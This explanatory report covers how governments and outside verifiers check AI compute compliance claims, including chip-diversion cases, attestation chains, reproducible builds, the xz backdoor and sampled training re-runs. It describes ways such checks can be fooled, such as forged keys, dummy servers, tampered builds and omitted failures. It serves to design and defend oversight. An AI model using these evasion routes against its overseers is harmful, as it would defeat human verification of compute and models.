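# Checking the Independent Verifiers of AI Compliance Claims: Software, Hardware Evidence and Site Inspections

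## What a verifier does and what it means to check one

In AI governance, verification means finding out whether a claim about an AI system is true, such as a claim about which model a company runs, how much computing power it used for training, or which country its chips are in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, uses the word to mean confirming a specific claim, commitment or property. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, separates verification from monitoring. A regulator uses monitoring to learn what happened and verification to learn whether the monitoring report is true.

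The operator is the company or state that makes the claim and runs the hardware. The verifier is the outside body that examines the evidence and declares the claim true or false. The relying party acts on that finding, and may be a customer, a regulator, an insurer or another government. Harack, Trager and colleagues call the operator the Prover in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The internet standard for remote attestation, summarized in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), has an attester, a verifier and a relying party. Sometimes one body fills two of the roles. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the regulator is also the verifier, so it does not rely on an outside examiner. Cases where the relying party acts on someone else's examination are harder, and more common in commerce.

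### Why the operator's word is not enough

An AI operator has an interest in whether its own compliance claims are accepted. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers compete on speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, and they describe self-assessment as companies "grading their own homework". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise concludes that self-reporting, which the EU, the US and China have introduced duties to provide, does not replace external oversight.

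A signed agreement may not keep AI chips out of restricted destinations. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese firm that assembled the rack, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian buyer, to which it had legally shipped the rack in late 2025. Gigabyte says it held every export permit and had signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the buyer, which it does not name, for an explanation.

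Malaysian officials had few records of their own to check such promises against. According to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026), companies need no permit to bring AI chips into the country, though since July 2025 they have needed one to take US chips out. Data centers need not disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The trade minister told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys the chips, and Malaysia asked the US for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he is also considering a law that would require companies planning data centers to disclose operators,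 locations and numbers of chips. These disclosures would give the government claims to check, which it now lacks, but they would still come from the companies.

US rules have a similar gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this requirement to the risk of diversion. The same rule places restrictions on selling remote computing to Chinese companies. For those sales, US officials expect exporters to keep records of the checks that a foreign data center has run on its own customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter therefore depends on the data center's own account of those checks.

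### A certificate for 10,000 servers

In a hypothetical case, a government licenses the export of 10,000 AI servers on the conditions that they stay in one named data center in Malaysia and run only one model, which the government has approved. The operator, a cloud company, declares that it meets both conditions. The government cannot station its own engineers in the building, so it accepts a certificate from a verifier, a specialist firm. The firm's program collects signed reports from the chips, and its inspectors visit and count the machines. The firm then certifies that the operator's claim is true.

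The government now has to trust the verifier instead of the operator, and it is badly placed to judge whether that trust is justified. Brundage and colleagues justify outside auditors partly by arguing that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. That is a good reason to hire a verifier, but it also means that the government usually cannot see how the verifier reached its finding.

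The certificate can be false because the verifier lies, for example when an analyst takes a bribe or the firm leaves out an awkward finding to keep a client. An honest verifier can also be wrong if its program compares the servers with an outdated list of approved software, or if an inspector counts one row twice. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks, because the systems keep changing.

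Forged evidence may deceive even a careful verifier. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the indictment of three men for allegedly conspiring to divert AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to Fortune (2026), the alleged scheme moved servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company in Southeast Asia. To fool auditors, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers and attached shipping labels that it had peeled off packages using hair dryers. One of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that nobody had accused the company itself of wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, an auditor who counted machines and read labels would have found nothing missing.

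A verifier's check can also be too narrow in scope. The verifier may be right about all 10,000 declared servers while the operator runs a different model on 2,000 others in the next hall. A claim to run only an approved model implies that no other model runs on undeclared machines, and good evidence about the declared machines cannot settle that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this harder task, in which the operator has to prove that no undeclared work ran on the cluster. The paper proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between the data center and the outside world, and having the operator show on request that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This would cover the next hall if it shares the connection, but not a second site in another town. Second sites also matter in law, because the US limit on computing power for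 Chinese customers can count capacity across linked data centers.

Readers can also assume on their own that a finding covers more than it does. Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centers where Speedmatrix, a company under investigation, rents space. In November 2026 the ministry had to explain that the visits were routine monitoring and, The Straits Times reports, did not mean that anyone had been cleared.

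### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Much of the evidence behind the certificate is digital, and a few ideas from cryptography and chip design carry most of it.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. A government that has kept the hash of the approved model can later check whether a file is identical to that model.

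The holder of a secret key can use it to put a **digital signature** on a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. If the operator changes "10,000" to "12,000" in the signed certificate, the check fails. A valid signature is evidence of where a statement came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was true.

A **measurement** is a hardware-recorded hash of the software that a machine has loaded. If the operator adds one line to the approved program before a server starts, the recorded hash will differ from the expected hash, provided that the expected hash came from someone trustworthy.

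In an **attestation**, a chip signs a report of its identity and its measurements. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which the device holds a unique key pair, its maker issues a certificate for the key, the device signs its claims, and the verifier compares the claims with a policy. For one of the 10,000 servers, the claims might be "a genuine chip of this type, which loaded software with this hash". Anyone with the right certificates can check such a report without going through the verifier.

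The **root of trust** is the key or component from which a chain of signatures starts. Lucid Computing, which sells verification, describes the chain in its guide *Independent Attestation Verification*. The chip maker's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the individual chip's key, which signs the attestation. The root certificate is signed only with its own key. Similarly, a border officer can check whether a state issued a passport but has no higher authority to ask about the state. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, users therefore have to assume that the attestation service issues no fake certificates and that nobody in the supply chain kept a copy of the hardware key. A forger with a copy could sign attestations for a server that does not exist.

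A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what it is running. The operator's administrator could switch the server off but should not be able to replace the approved model while it runs in the TEE. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* highlights Nvidia's H100, which has a TEE on the AI chip itself, but says the technique needs more research before regulators can rely on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that TEEs would keep data confidential from every state. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer TEE-protected runs to customers who call the models they host.

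### Whom the certificate depends on

A trusted component is any person, firm, program or device whose failure or dishonesty could let a false claim pass. The government in the example depends on at least six trusted components.

| Trusted component | What the government takes on trust | How a false certificate could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's staff | They report everything they found | An analyst deletes the 300 servers that failed |
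| The verifier's software | It applies the right rules and holds the right list of expected measurements | A bug or a planted line of code marks every server as approved |
| The chip maker | It guards its keys, certifies only real chips and builds chips that report correctly | Someone with a copied key signs reports for servers that are not there |
| The data center | Its owner gives true records of doors, power and network lines | The floor plan omits a second hall |
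| The inspectors | They choose where to look and can tell a working server from a dummy | They count labeled boxes in a room that the operator has prepared |
| Whoever pays | The fee does not depend on the finding | The operator lets it be known that the next contract does |

The data center has its own row because its owner is often not the operator. Speedmatrix, for instance, is a tenant in the Malaysian buildings it uses. A separate landlord's records have some value as a second source, but if the operator owns the building, the records come from the operator too.

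The rows also affect one another. Whoever pays can influence both the staff and the inspectors, and the chip maker earns money when the servers its keys authenticate are sold. But a longer list is not always weaker. If the inspectors' count has to match the number of servers that attest, a forger with a copied key has to deceive the inspectors too.

### Three meanings of "checked"

Verifiers like to advertise that customers can check their work. The word covers three quite different arrangements.

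In the most demanding one, the relying party repeats the check itself. Lucid Computing tells customers how to download the raw attestations and test them against the certificates of AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Lucid overstates what this achieves when it claims in its guide that a customer who does so trusts "only the hardware vendor's cryptography". In the same guide, it acknowledges that an attestation is a snapshot, that it doesn't protect against hardware flaws, and that the customer still trusts the registry of expected measurements, which Lucid publishes. Comparing a server's hash with that registry confirms that the server runs the software Lucid expects, but doesn't show what that software does.

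*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favors a form of the same idea that requires no trust in the hardware. It uses cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as declared, which anyone can check. These proofs take a lot of computation to produce, and they don't show where a machine is or what nearby machines are running. A government cannot recount servers from its own office the way it can recompute a signature.

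"Checked" may instead mean that several parties with opposed interests have repeated the work. The relying party then only needs to know that someone with a motive to find a fault has looked and was free to report one; it need not understand the evidence itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a computing version in which several providers run the same job, a referee settles disputes, and only one provider needs to be honest. Harack and colleagues suggest that many actors build private tests at the same time and compare the results, with closer examination where they differ, or that neutral states take part. Such parties can be hard to find, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects cases in which no third party has the trust of all sides. A company can also invite an opponent to attack its product. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid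 Computing plans to have a government-funded institute do this under a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, with negative results published. However, opposed checkers cannot catch a fault they share. For example, three rival auditors who all trust the same chip maker's root key will all accept a report signed with a stolen copy of a chip's key.

The word usually means only that a supervisor can detect and punish a bad check. Brundage and colleagues assign this role to governments, which would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the firms, and act against negligent or misleading audits. (They also grade audits in four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much each assumes.) Punishment can deter a verifier from lying or working carelessly, but it does little against a forgery good enough to deceive a diligent firm. It also deters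 nobody if the supervisor never learns that a certificate was false, and the supervisor can learn this only if somebody repeats at least some of the checks.

A supervisor is also one more party to trust. Harack and colleagues discuss a narrower version of this problem, in which a verifier's secret tests might spy on the operator. The tests then need checking, and so do the checks on the tests. They offer several partial remedies and leave it to others to find a robust one.

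### Removing trust or exchanging it

Some checks remove a component that the government has to trust. If the government runs its own program on the raw attestations, an analyst at the verifier can no longer hide the 300 servers that failed. Other checks replace one trusted component with another. With attestation, the government no longer has to trust the operator about which software is running, but it has to trust the chip maker instead. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", shifting it to the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

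Exchanging one component for another can still be worthwhile, depending on who relies on it. A US agency may be content to trust an American chip maker, but a rival government may suspect a hidden backdoor in the same chip, which is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board wants several states to audit the components together. So for each row of the table, the questions are whether a check removes the component or only exchanges it for another and, if so, whether the particular party relying on the replacement has better reason to trust it.

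## Rebuilding the verifier's software from its source code

The certificate for the 10,000 servers depends on a program that sorts chip reports into passes and failures. The verifier can publish this program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, for outsiders to inspect. But the verifier actually runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. Suppose a bribed employee adds a line that approves all of this operator's servers, compiles the program and then deletes the line. The certificate would be false because the binary would still contain the instructions from that line, even though the published source code would not show it. An intruder on the machine that compiles the program could tamper with the binary in the same way without anyone at the firm knowing.

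Ordinary software has the same weakness. Most people install binaries that somebody else compiled, and Levsen (2026) writes in *reproduce.debian.net* that nobody, including the people who build them, really knows how these binaries correspond to the source code. Levsen works on Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, whose volunteers have spent more than ten years working on a remedy.

That remedy is the reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code in the same declared environment gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The government can then compile the verifier's source code and compare the result with the program the verifier uses. If the two are identical, the government no longer has to trust the verifier's build machines or the people with access to them.

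### From source code to a public record

The verifier first has to specify the exact source code. Programmers keep code in a repository, which stores each saved state of the project as a "commit" with its own hash. The verifier should name the commit, since a label such as "version 4.2" is only a convention and can be missing or wrong. Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to trace 2,984 popular Python packages back to their commits. Version labels did not lead to the commit for 15% of them, according to the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes and tests reproducible builds.

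The rebuild also needs the same versions of the build tools, because two versions of a compiler can translate the same line of source code differently. Debian records the build environment, including package versions, in a .buildinfo file. The Debian Wiki describes a program that recreates this environment by searching an archive of old packages for a date when all the listed versions were available, then installing them.

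Even with identical tools, two builds of a program may differ because the build process copies information from its surroundings into the file. Levsen lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by the folder in which the build took place, and then everything else. Programmers deal with timestamps by having the tools use one declared date instead of the clock. Other causes are harder to find. Builds of one Debian package, condor, gave inconsistent results until a developer noticed that they contained the version of the build machine's operating system kernel.

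Several parties then compile the code on machines with different owners. According to the June report of Reproducible Builds (2026), the developers of DevGuard, a security tool, build each release on both GitHub's servers and a separate platform, container.gov.de, and compare the hashes. An intruder would have to alter both builds in the same way to avoid detection.

Finally, the verifier enters the commit, the environment and the hash in an append-only public log. Such a log usually combines the hashes of all its entries into a single top hash, which its operator signs. Changing an old entry changes the top hash, so anyone who kept an earlier top hash can detect the change. This makes it risky for the verifier to show the government one program and use another for a favored client, since both would have to be in the log. The log doesn't stop the verifier from logging a bad program, and it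 only helps if somebody reads it. Readers also need to compare top hashes, because a dishonest log operator could show different logs to different people.

### A match and a mismatch

Suppose the verifier logs version 4.2 of its program with a hash that begins 7c1e90ab. A government laboratory and a university each compile the commit named in the log, and both get the same hash. This confirms that the program matches the published code, but someone still has to read that code. The government also needs to know that the verifier used this program for the certificate. It can run its own copy on the raw chip reports, or compare the hash with a chip's measurement of the verifier's machine.

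For version 4.3, the verifier logs the hash d2604f18, but the laboratory's build produces 5be37a99. The hashes alone are not enough to tell how large the difference is or who caused it. If the university also gets 5be37a99, the verifier probably caused the mismatch. If the university gets a third result, the build is not reproducible. The laboratory should then compare the two binaries with a tool such as diffoscope, which unpacks files and lists their differences. If the only difference is a date in a header, the verifier can remove the date, publish a new release and show that the hashes agree. But if the difference is in the routine that compares measurements, the government should keep both files, demand the build records and suspend every certificate that relied on version 4.3 until it has rechecked the raw reports with its own build.

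Many mismatches have innocent causes. In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a case in which the rebuilding service of Arch Linux, another free operating system, listed the search tool grep as reproducible, but a user who rebuilt it got a different file. The build process fetches translations from a remote site, so its result can change over time. Distribution may also cause a mismatch. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Relying parties who see many such cases may get used to accepting mismatches without investigating them, which would help an attacker. The government should therefore accept an innocent explanation only after it has removed the supposed cause and obtained a match.

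### How often it works

Debian measures reproducibility in two ways. The first is a stress test in which Debian's machines build each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of the packages in the next Debian release as reproducible in this test on ordinary 64-bit PC processors. The second checks whether an outsider can recreate the files that Debian distributes. In a follow-up to the release team's announcement, Gevers (2026) argues that this second measurement is the one that matters to users. Only this measurement can reveal a compromised build machine, because the stress test doesn't examine the files that machine produced.

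Results on the second measurement have improved quickly. *Reproducible Builds* (Levsen, 2024) reported that fewer than 30% of the distributed packages passed in November 2024. By May 2026 Levsen reported 97.2% for the next release on the same type of processor, with 512 source packages still failing, and 95.6% for the current release. Security updates for the current release reached only 82.7%. There are few of them, so a handful of failures moves the figure, but users also install them in the greatest hurry. That month Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must be reproducible to enter the next release and that existing ones must not become less reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible may stay for now.

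A verifier's program is likely to resemble other software more than Debian. Much AI software uses Python, and Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular Python releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's were byte-for-byte identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores certain differences under fixed rules, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9%, respectively, of the rebuilds that used equivalent source code. A government that relies on such a program also has to trust its rules, because they determine which differences count. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, are reproducible even less often. Solarin sampled 2,000 software projects that had instructions for building a container. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February that 56% of the projects could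 produce one, and only 2.7% of those containers were reproducible without changes to the build setup.

Software that was once reproducible may also stop being so over time. Nanni and colleagues retested 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched. Most of the failures came from missing dependencies, the outside code that a program needs. A government that may have to re-examine a certificate in five years should therefore keep its own copy of the tools and dependencies from the start, when this is easy, because they may be impossible to get later.

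Few people run rebuilding services. In May 2026, Levsen counted five or six for all of Debian and asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" A new tool, repro-threshold, lets Debian users accept only packages that at least a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed. This helps only if the rebuilders are independent of one another, and a specialist verifier with a dozen clients may have no outside rebuilder unless a client pays for one. Public logs of the rebuild results are also missing. Levsen appealed for help with them in *Reproducible Builds, a very brief summary of the last 12 years* (2025) and still listed them as future work in 2026.

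Two recent proposals would remove a relying party's need for rebuilders. Kettle, a system by Arko and Asad, compiles the program inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a record of the source code, the tools and the result. The relying party then has to trust the chip maker instead of whoever runs the build machine. Ron and Monperrus remove the need to trust the chip maker by running the compiler in a way that produces a cryptographic proof that this compiler built the program from the given source code.

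### Apple's public log

Unlike Debian, Apple has a public log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to publishing in an append-only log the measurements of all code that runs on these servers, and to releasing the binaries of every production version. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers that attest to software in the log, so it should refuse to send anything to a server running an unlisted version. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), Apple also supplies tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, start a release on their own Mac and modify it.

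Outsiders cannot rebuild the whole system, because Apple publishes the source code of only some components. They have to study the rest as machine code, which is slow and makes a well-hidden flaw easier to miss. The log gives them good evidence that the software they studied is the software in use, but they cannot confirm that it was built from any particular source code. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and releasing its binary, so phones may rely on software that no outsider has yet been able to examine. Apple also designs the chips, signs the code and publishes the log, so it remains the root of trust for its own claims.

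A verifier that regards its source code as a trade secret could copy this arrangement. It would give the government less assurance than a rebuild, but much more than a promise from the verifier.

### What a rebuild would have caught in xz

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for about two years and become one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor, which on some systems let the holder of a secret key run commands through the login service.

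The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted it and inserted it into the program was only in the release archive, the package of source files that Debian and others download to build xz. The script inserted the code only when xz was being built as a Debian or Red Hat style package for 64-bit PC processors.

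A rebuild from the repository would therefore have produced a clean program that did not match the distributed one. But a rebuild from the release archive, in the declared environment, would have run the same script and reproduced the backdoor exactly. Muto and Suzaki, in a paper that Reproducible Builds covered in June 2026, make the general point that rebuilding can repeat a compromised build without detecting it. Debian's current test would also have passed the backdoored version, because it starts from the source files that Debian used.

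The comparison that mattered in this case was between the archive and the repository. It is difficult because release archives routinely contain extra tool-generated files, so they rarely match the repository even when everybody is honest. Li and colleagues propose sorting the discrepancies into added files and altered ones, which gives a reviewer a shorter list. In the running example, the government should build from the named commit and ask the verifier to account for every file in the release that the commit lacks.

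If Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, every rebuild would have matched. The disguised test files were already there in public, and reviewers had not noticed the disguise.

A rebuild is more useful against an attack on the build process. Early in 2026 attackers got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to AI models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a hijacked build system can still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce the file. An independent build from the project's source code should have given a different hash from the published release.

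### Flaws, compilers and settings

A program built faithfully from insecure source code is still insecure. For example, the verifier's program might never check whether two reports came from the same chip. The operator could then install 5,000 servers, have each report twice and receive a certificate for 10,000. Everyone who rebuilt the program would still get the matching hash. To find the error, the government needs reviewers who read the code, and it can also feed the program false reports to see whether it rejects them. Few reviewers can read everything. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects of the kind that make up an AI system draw in 11,508 further packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. A thorough review becomes feasible if the verifier keeps its program small, with few dependencies.

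The compiler may also be compromised. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to that version too. The source code of both programs can then contain no trace of the tricks. If all the rebuilders use this compiler, their results will match, but every copy will contain the backdoor.

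David A. Wheeler's answer, published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling, which tests a suspect compiler, A, with the help of an unrelated one, T. The checker compiles A's source code with T. The resulting compiler should behave as A does, though its bytes will differ because T generates different machine code. The checker then uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A's build is reproducible, the output will be bit-for-bit identical to A unless A contains a trick that is absent from its source code. T may have other faults, as long as it does not contain the same trick. The method cannot detect a backdoor written openly into A's source code, and it requires a second compiler that can compile that code. Huberdeau's recent master's thesis makes such a compiler easier to find. It presents a small one that can build itself from readable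 source code with any standard Unix command shell, and many unrelated shells exist.

A rebuild also doesn't cover the settings the program reads when it starts, such as the list of approved measurements or the number of servers that may fail before the program refuses a certificate. In the earlier example with 300 failed servers, the same program would refuse the certificate if that limit were zero and issue it if the limit were 500. The verifier may have reason to keep some settings from the operator, such as the rule that selects servers for closer examination. It can still log a hash of the settings file before the check and show the file to the government afterwards. It should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, or the operator could find a short secret by hashing every likely value.

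The operator's own software has the same gap. Cesarano and Monperrus describe filters that block or rewrite a model's answers, and routing rules that send requests to another version of the model. An operator can change either without changing the approved model's file. The government's list of approved software should therefore include the filters and routing rules as well as the model.

### Why a trained model is different

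An AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Repeating the training rarely produces the same weights, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations can therefore change the answer. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 plus 1 minus 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 minus 100,000,000 plus 1 gives 1. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that may vary with timing, and Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the differences compound over millions of training steps. As a result, two runs usually end with different weights and different hashes even when nobody has tampered with either. If a company hands over a model with a hidden backdoor, the failure of a second run to match it is therefore not evidence of tampering.

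Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, considers exact repetition difficult but possible. He cites Chen and colleagues, who in 2022 reproduced seven models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices and replacing the operations that varied. For models in use, he cites the company Thinking Machines Lab, which got identical output from an 8-billion-parameter model in 1,000 runs. This cut the number of requests the system could handle by about 61.5%, a loss that another team later reduced to about 34%. But Hatta accepts that asking most parties to retrain a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic at 2026 prices, and exact results are not guaranteed across different types of chip. So for the largest models, his practical conclusion is close to that of Cesarano and Monperrus.

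The government in the example can do its check without retraining the model, because its condition concerns which model runs, and it can compare any file's hash with that of the approved weights. But operators often store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the hash and can change the model's answers, even though the model's name stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus count this conversion among the steps that give the same result each time, so the government can repeat it on the approved file and compare hashes. They recommend checking the preparation of the training data in the same way. Only the training itself would then need another kind of evidence.

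That evidence matters if the government approved the model because of how its developer claimed to have trained it, for instance without certain data. One option is to have hardware record the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated this with a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. The module records what software is on the machine and ties the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights. A checker with access to the data can then confirm that it matches the record. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and ran on Microsoft's cloud with public data. No third party had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data. The method also requires trust in the hardware that keeps the record.

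The other option is to repeat part of the training. Hatta suggests letting third parties repeat samples of a training run, and stating in advance how far the results may deviate and which statistical test will be used to judge them. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals and log their hashes before the checker chooses any samples. The checker would then start from one saved state, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. If a run has 1,000 such segments and the developer falsified 10 of them, a checker who repeats 50 at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 5%. A falsified segment will still pass the check if the tampering moved the weights by less than the permitted deviation, so a looser tolerance reduces false alarms but lets larger changes go undetected.

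## Testing hardware evidence without going through the verifier

The government can learn which hash the approved program should have by rebuilding the software, but it still has to find out whether the operator's 10,000 servers have loaded that program. The verifier does this by collecting attestations from the chips, and the government can collect and test them too.

### Who does what in an attestation

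In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the roles in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document for information and not as a formal standard. Applied to the running example, the roles look like this:

| Role | What it does | If the verifier runs the check | If the government runs the check |
|---|---|---|---|
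| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The operator's server | The operator's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can report correctly, for example by certifying its key | The chip maker | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that a good machine should report | The verifier, for its own software | The government's rebuild |
| Verifier | Tests the evidence against a policy and issues a result | The specialist firm | The government |
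| Relying party | Acts on the result | The government | The government |

Birkholz and colleagues compare one common arrangement to a passport, which a citizen gets from one authority and shows to others. Lucid Computing issues its certificate, which it calls an AI Passport, from a verifier on its own platform. But a relying party can also be the verifier, and ordinary users have long filled both roles without noticing. According to *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, the messaging app Signal has used attestation this way since 2017, when its phone app began checking the software on the servers that match users' contacts.

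### The check, step by step

Lucid's guide to independent verification is a useful worked example, but it is a vendor's account of its own product, and the documentation's home page is titled "Private Alpha".

The government first sends each server a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The chip puts the nonce in its report and signs the whole report. If the signed report contains the right nonce, the chip must have signed it after the government chose the number, so the operator can't be replaying an old report. The measurements may still be older than the signature, because a chip can record them at startup and sign them weeks later.

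Lucid's procedure begins later, when the customer downloads a bundle of evidence from Lucid. The bundle includes a nonce, and Lucid says its procedure proves that the evidence is fresh. But the guide has no step in which the customer chooses the nonce, so the customer depends on Lucid for fresh evidence. The customer also depends on Lucid for complete evidence, because if Lucid withheld the bundles of 300 failed servers, the other 9,700 would still pass.

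The government should instead send its own nonces to the servers and require the operator, as a license condition, to let them through. It should also record the identity of every chip when it licenses the export, and check the replies against that list. Otherwise one chip could answer for two servers, or a genuine chip from elsewhere could answer for a missing one. The maker's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it is one of the licensed chips.

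An AI server produces several reports. Its main processor, usually from AMD or Intel, reports which software image it started. Each AI chip reports its model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its TEE is switched on. If 10,000 servers had eight AI chips each, a common number, the government would receive 10,000 processor reports and 80,000 AI chip reports. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the US research organization MITRE and two companies, proposes failing a whole server if any one of its AI chips fails the check.

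The nonces for the processor and the AI chips would come from the same inputs, such as the government's random number and the public key of the encrypted connection. The government could then repeat the calculation to confirm that all the reports belong to the same session. Without this link, the operator could combine a new processor report with old reports from AI chips that it has since sold.

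The AI chips' reports don't identify the AI model, so the approved software image needs a small program that hashes the model's weights and loads them only if the hash matches the approved model's. If the processor's report matches that image, the government has good evidence that the server loaded the approved model.

Next, the government checks that the signatures trace back to the chip maker. For an AMD processor, Lucid has the customer download the certificates for the root key, an intermediate key and the individual chip's key from AMD's own service. The customer then checks each signature and compares the root certificate's fingerprint with the one AMD publishes. The guide prints only the first few characters of the fingerprints and refers readers to the makers' websites. This is sound, because a check on Lucid should not rely on a fingerprint supplied by Lucid.

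The customer's tools have to be independent too. The guide includes a short program that supposedly "bypasses Lucid", but the program calls a library that Lucid wrote, and Lucid could make that library report success for anything. The guide also has commands for OpenSSL, a widely used free cryptography tool. The government should use those or write its own program.

Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* shows a much weaker check, which only reads a field in the passport indicating whether the attestation came from hardware. Lucid's software sets this field to "false" when it simulates attestations for developers, so the customer relies on Lucid to set it correctly. Customers could detect a simulated report themselves by checking the signatures, because it wouldn't trace back to any chip maker's root key.

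A genuine chip can still run firmware with a known security flaw. The government therefore sets a minimum firmware version and checks that the chip's debugging functions are off. The minimum also stops the operator from going back to an older, flawed version. Lucid's guide says that a report from outdated firmware "may still be valid" and refers the customer to the maker's advisories. A government checking 10,000 servers needs a fixed rule, such as a 30-day deadline for installing security updates.

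The government also has to ask whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates, for example after a key leaked. Nvidia answers such queries online, and its *API Documentation* gives a sample command for sending one. The sample omits the nonce and turns off signature checking, so someone who controlled the network could forge a reply that the certificate is still good. The government should include the nonce and check the signature. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists fields that record whether the nonce matched and whether the reply was valid.

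Suppose 9,930 servers pass, 40 have outdated firmware, 25 don't respond and 5 report an unexpected measurement. The 40 need an update and another test. The 25 may be broken or gone, so somebody has to look for them. The 5 unexpected measurements are the most worrying, but the operator may have installed a new release before the government had rebuilt it.

### Where the expected measurement comes from

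For the final comparison, Lucid directs customers to its own registry of expected measurements. Suppose a bribed employee changes Lucid's program so that it approves any model, and enters the new program's hash in the registry. The server loads the program, the chip correctly reports its hash, and the hash matches the registry. A customer who follows every step of the guide will confirm that the server is running the program Lucid lists, but won't detect that the employee tampered with it.

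An independent rebuild avoids this circularity. The government compiles the source code, calculates the measurement that a processor should report for the compiled software, and compares it with the chip's report. A reviewer can find the employee's change if it is in the source code, and the measurements will differ if it is not. The registry is then convenient but unnecessary, and a disagreement between it and the rebuild is a warning.

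The measurement covers the starting image of a whole virtual machine. On AMD processors it also depends on launch settings such as the number of virtual processors, so the verifier has to disclose these settings along with the source code.

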